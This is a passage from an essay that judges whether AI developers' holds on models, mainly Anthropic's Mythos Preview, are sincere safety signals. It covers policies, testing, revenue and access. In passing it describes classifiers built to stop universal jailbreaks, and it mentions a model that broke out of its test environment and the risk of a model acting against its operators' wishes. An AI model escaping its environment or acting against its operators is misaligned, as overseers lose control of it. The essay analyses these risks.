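In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for CSET. They described four ways of making a signal costly:

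| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example from the report | Possible equivalent in a hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public promise | A public commitment to test AI models | Announcing what will end the hold |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities | Paying outsiders to test the product |
| Instalment costs | Over time, as the commitment continues | Continued checks on AI systems | Losing sales every month |
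| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the cost later | Investment in models that are easier to interpret | Building safeguards that later make the product fit to sell |

Under Spence's condition, an expensive signal is informative only if the expense is harder to justify for a company that is bluffing. Building a testing laboratory might not meet this condition, because a rich company with a harmless product could build one as easily as a company with a dangerous product.

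The three read Anthropic's delay of Claude in 2022 as an instalment cost, because the company gave up possible revenue to avoid "frantic corner-cutting" of the kind that followed ChatGPT. The Decoder quotes this passage in *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. OpenAI published a "system card" describing GPT-4's risks when it released the model in 2023, but they considered this a less successful signal because the launch of ChatGPT had already started a race.

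Reading Claude's delay as a sign of sincere caution is plausible but incomplete. Amodei has since said that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting, according to Tech Newsday, but nobody could be sure of that in 2022. A company that expects to lose little by waiting sends a weaker signal, even if the loss turns out to be large. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

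### The dispute on OpenAI's board

Toner was on OpenAI's board when she helped write this praise for its rival. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reprimanded her. In an email quoted by the New York Times and reproduced in Mowshowitz (2023), *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, he told colleagues that the report was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. He wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the report as an academic paper. Senior OpenAI leaders then discussed whether to remove her from the board.

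The board dismissed Altman that November, but he returned within five days and Toner lost her seat. She later said he had lied to other directors to push her out (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Altman reportedly called his own approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative. Toner also said the board had already been seriously discussing his dismissal, so the report was not the only cause of the dispute.

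The episode suggests that OpenAI's leaders thought a public comparison of safety signals could hurt the company. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, concluded in 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They were not neutral, because they had lost a bitter fight with OpenAI's chief executive, but they had seen how the company made decisions.

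### A danger that others can check

A developer that names a specific danger risks being proved wrong. Anthropic took that risk with Mythos Preview when it published cryptographic hashes of its reports on unrepaired flaws, because it would later have to produce reports that matched them. OpenAI's 2019 list of possible misuses of GPT-2 carried much less of this risk because it gave no dates or amounts.

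But a sincere developer may have to be vague. Kaminsky could not explain the DNS flaw in public without helping attackers, and publishing a method for making a dangerous virus would carry the same risk. A developer can also support one claim in detail while leaving another untested. Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Mythos Preview, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes, but only about six pages covered hacking. The tests on those pages compared the model only with Anthropic's earlier ones, so they could show that the model was dangerous but not that rivals had nothing similar.

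A danger that can be checked is strong evidence that the developer has something to fear. But such a danger can also be good advertising, so it is weak evidence that fear was the main reason for the hold.

### Outside testers who can publish

Outside tests are most convincing when the tester chooses what to test and can publish the results. The UK AI Security Institute's results for Mythos Preview were convincing partly because the Institute also described the limits of its simulated attacks. Anthropic could have made its warning more credible by letting the Institute publish first and keeping its own announcement plain, though software makers might then have paid less attention.

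Companies often object that testers could leak a model, and testers worry that a company will train its model on their questions. A trial in August 2026 showed a way to avoid both problems. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights, and Google did not see the questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how both sides approved the code before the encrypted weights and questions entered a sealed part of Google's computer system. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

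The Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite case makes secrecy a weaker excuse for refusing outside tests, although that model was small and already on sale. The developer still decides whether to allow a test. A tester that depends on the developer for access to its next model may also hesitate to criticise the current one.

### A threshold written beforehand: Claude Opus 4

A company that decides in advance which test results will trigger safeguards can't easily invent a danger when a hold becomes convenient. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, required stronger protection for any model that could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

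In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with this protection, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), before establishing whether the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tests, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out the danger, so it added the safeguards as a precaution and continued testing.

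Anthropic held back certain answers instead of the whole model. Separate AI models, called classifiers, checked each request and Claude's reply as it was being written, and blocked a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic trained the classifiers on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless requests. The classifiers were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, wordings that reliably defeat a model's safeguards. Someone making a weapon would need answers to a long series of questions, so stopping a reliable jailbreak matters more than blocking one well-known fact. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks and let some vetted organisations bypass the classifiers.

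This was a good signal in several respects. Anthropic had written the threshold in advance and chose the more cautious option when the tests were unclear. It admitted that the classifiers used extra computing power and would sometimes block legitimate requests. It also said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

But the costs were moderate because Anthropic could still sell the model. ASL-3 also included measures against theft of the model's weights, which any company would want to protect because they are valuable.

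Anthropic had also changed an earlier promise. In 2023 it committed to define the next safety level, ASL-4, and its early-warning tests by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that when Opus 4 was released, the policy had general thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy, and that changes needed its board's approval. It had disclosed the change in a marked-up document linked from its website, which Obsolete considered too inconspicuous.

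A written threshold binds a company only until the company changes it. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its policy again in early 2026, so that its promise to delay dangerous models applied only while it believed it had a significant lead. A company could sincerely argue for such a change, because a delay achieves little if a rival releases the same capability. But the new condition also allows commercial competition to end a safety commitment.

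### Did Anthropic break its own policy over Mythos?

The policy in force when Anthropic began using Mythos Preview required it to publish "Risk Reports" every three to six months. It also had to publish a discussion of a new model's risks between reports in two situations:

- when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in the last report;
- within 30 days of determining that a model it used internally posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

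Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and some partner companies received it several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic published its discussion of the risks on 7 April, 42 days after the internal release. The blog post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company probably broke the first rule and may have broken the second.

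The argument about the first rule depends on what "publicly deployed" means. Anthropic cited this rule in its system card as the reason for publishing in April, although the general public still could not use the model. The question raised in the post is why giving the model to about 40 more organisations would count as public deployment when giving it to the launch partners earlier did not. One commenter replied that the phrase naturally means that a member of the public can use the model. On that reading, Anthropic had broken no rule, and the passage in the system card may have been left over from an earlier plan to release the model.

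The second rule is even vaguer. Anthropic judged the risk of the model causing harm by acting on its own to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", which may or may not be a significant increase. The policy also set no deadline for making that judgement after an internal release, so the 30 days might not have started in February.

Anthropic did not answer in that discussion. Another commenter complained that the company had a habit of implying a commitment and later retreating to a narrower reading of the text. The post describes the matter as mostly a dispute over details, but expresses concern about a company that can't reliably follow its own checklist.

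The first accusation is stronger, but neither is certain. A late document is also little evidence of whether Anthropic restricted Mythos for safety or for profit. The dispute mainly shows that a rule with undefined terms constrains a company only weakly. A policy would be a better signal if outsiders could check for themselves whether the company had followed it.

### An exit condition

Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, accuses AI companies of repeating a "scare, hype, release" trick for seven years. The same people have sometimes been involved. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Jack Clark led the OpenAI policy team that decided to withhold GPT-2, before co-founding Anthropic.

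But a sincere developer might also warn people, wait until the product is safer and then release it. An exit condition helps distinguish a sincere hold from a commercial one, because outsiders can check whether the release followed progress on safety or merely a good moment to sell.

The condition for release can be a safety standard instead of a date, since a fixed delay can be too short for a hard problem or needlessly long for an easy one. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work on its Astra model over fears about the model's hacking skills, but said it would eventually release it. Axios thought this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically for that reason. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Toner argued that such pauses should give companies "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard.

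A company that judges its own progress can set an easy standard or decide that it has met a hard one. Axios saw no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would wait long enough. It is hard to write a condition for ending a hold when nobody yet understands the danger, so the lack of one in the first weeks is weak evidence that the hold is insincere.

### Real lost revenue

Lost sales are the signal closest to education in Spence's model, and they may now mount up quickly. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that developers recover much of the cost of a leading model in the first few months after its release, before competitors catch up. Ball was criticising government limits on releases, but each week of a voluntary hold also uses up part of that period.

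Outsiders can't easily judge how much a company gave up by not selling a product, because they don't know how many customers it could have served. Anthropic may have been short of computing capacity when it restricted Mythos Preview, which would put it closer to the scarce-computing columns in the worked example. Useful evidence would include its spare capacity, the orders it turned away and any internal sales forecast from before the decision. A later boast about the size of the sacrifice is much weaker evidence, because the company gives up nothing by making it.

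### Making a product worse on purpose

A developer can sacrifice quality instead of time. In another invented example, a developer removes material about cyberattacks from a model's training data before publishing the weights. This lowers the model's score on a hacking test from 90 to 80 per cent.

The model's failure rate doubles, from 10 to 20 per cent. Developers compete on test scores, so one that didn't worry about misuse would have little reason to lower its scores. The method also suits open weights better than a filter does, because users can't restore the missing knowledge by switching something off.

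But the developer may be giving up only a small part of its progress. If its previous model scored 30 per cent, the new one keeps 50 of a possible 60 points of improvement. Customers who want help with ordinary programming may also lose very little. The new model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaces, and users can try to restore the lost skill with further training. Anyone with the published weights can check the score of 80 per cent, but checking the 90 per cent would require the unreleased version.

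Such a cut would be a moderate signal of concern, because it would show that the developer accepts a worse score, but not that it would give up much money. It would also take away some of the skill that defenders could have used to test their own systems.

### Access by defensive need

If a hold is meant to protect people, the first users should be those who can repair something. Kaminsky and CERT gave the details of the DNS flaw to the makers of DNS software because only they could write the patches. A developer maximising its income would instead choose the customers who pay the most.

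Some of the organisations with important software to repair were also attractive customers for Mythos Preview, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose software billions of people use. Access decisions are more informative about motive for poor organisations with important software and rich ones with little to repair. Anthropic's credits and donations helped some open-source projects, but curl's lead developer never got to use the model himself.

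Strict selection is useful only if the developer enforces it. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, through a contractor's access to another company's systems. This was a security failure, not evidence of a commercial motive. A longer list of users who needed the model would also have given outsiders more ways in, so a sincere developer may have good reason to keep the list short.

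### Limits on the developer's own use

A company that fears what a model may do on its own should be careful with it internally too. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that its staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, data generation and other work, often with little supervision. The model could not manage access permissions, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that Anthropic was assessing.

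This use is consistent with Anthropic's fear of criminals, but it is harder to reconcile with the separate risk that the model might act against its operators' wishes. Anthropic judged that risk to be very low and monitored the model's work. The company also profited from using the model, so it had an incentive to judge the risk low.

A developer's limits on its own use of a model are a strong signal of sincerity when the danger it describes comes from the model itself, because those limits slow its research. They are a much weaker signal when the danger comes from outsiders.

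### Published results, including bad ones

In the same document, Anthropic admits to errors in how it trained, monitored, tested and secured Mythos Preview. It did not think these errors made the model dangerous, but wrote that such standards would be "insufficient for more capable future models". Anthropic would have no obvious reason to include this in an advertisement.

Anthropic also removed some passages from the public version, partly to protect commercial secrets. It gave the full text to its technical staff and promised to show it to some outside reviewers, who could comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. This is better than asking readers to trust the company, but the public still can't tell whether the cuts removed the most embarrassing passages.

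Some bad results also make a product sound impressive. A report that a model broke out of its test environment reveals a failure of control, but it also advertises the model's skill. Results that make a rival look better are more convincing evidence of sincerity. For example, Anthropic used automated conversations to test OpenAI's models for bad behaviour and reported that o3 often did as well as or better than Anthropic's own best public models.

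Companies also choose which results to stress. When the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* asked Anthropic about the charge of hype, a spokeswoman pointed to an update on the thousands of serious flaws that the company and its partners had found. The same update gave the far smaller number that open-source maintainers had patched. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the number of flaws patched, though only the number found supported its case.

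### The same conduct when nobody is watching

Private conduct is good evidence because it can't be meant to impress the public. Internal emails, sales forecasts and minutes from before an announcement could show whether staff discussed the danger or the publicity first. Anthropic's delay of Claude in 2022 partly passes this test, since the company kept the chatbot for internal testing when few outsiders were paying attention. But most of what people know about its reasons comes from Anthropic's own later accounts.

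Even people close to a company may not see how it makes decisions. Toner said that OpenAI's board learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. Hetzner also reports that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they broke a promise not to criticise the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. Still, observers can infer little from former staff's silence if speaking out could cost them their shares.

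Leaked documents can also mislead. People who expect an email to become public may write it with outsiders in mind, and a leaker may choose the most damaging email to release. The best evidence would be a complete set of records that an independent investigator could examine.

### What no outward sign can show

In the worked example, the developer of the dangerous product avoids 100 in expected liability. Suppose instead that it faces no lawsuits but cares about the victims as much as about losing 100. The table and the decision stay the same, so an observer can't tell from what the developer pays whether it is acting from conscience or fear of being sued.

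Observers also can't tell from outward signs what a developer with several motives would have done without the commercial reward, because nobody can repeat the decision with that motive removed.

Even a perfect signal shows only what the developer believed. A company that wrongly believes its product is dangerous will accept the same losses as one that is right, so independent tests are needed to establish whether the danger is real.

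### Four holds scored

"Partly" means that the sign was present for some people, for some of the time or in a weak form.

| Sign | Encryption controls | Kaminsky's DNS flaw | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, checkable danger | Partly: much was secret | Yes: he briefed experts | Partly: a list of misuses, few tests | Yes |
| Outside testers free to publish | Partly: an expert panel published criticism | No, until his talk | Partly: OpenAI could block papers on safety grounds | Partly: the UK institute could, most researchers had no access |
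| Threshold written beforehand | Partly: 40 bits, with no known analysis | Unknown | No | No: the policy did not require the hold |
| Exit condition | No | Yes: a date | Partly: a date for review | Partly: better safeguards, with no stated standard |
| Real lost revenue | No: companies bore the losses | Unknown | Unknown | Partly: amount unknown |
| Access by defensive need | Partly: exceptions for banks | Yes | Partly: four research partners | Partly |
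| Limits on its own use | No | Unknown | Unknown | Partly: a 24-hour check, then heavy use |
| Published results, including bad ones | Partly | Yes, at his talk | Yes | Partly: some passages removed |
| Same conduct in private | Partly: a secret FBI report shows the same fear | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Adding up the scores would mislead, because some signs are more informative than others and some suit certain technologies better. Kaminsky scores well partly because software makers could repair the DNS flaw by a fixed date. The encryption controls score badly, although the FBI's secret report suggests that its fear of criminals using encryption was sincere. A low score is therefore a reason to ask for more evidence, not proof that a hold is insincere. For Mythos Preview, the most useful evidence would show how much spare computing capacity Anthropic had in April 2026 and what it discussed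 internally before the announcement.
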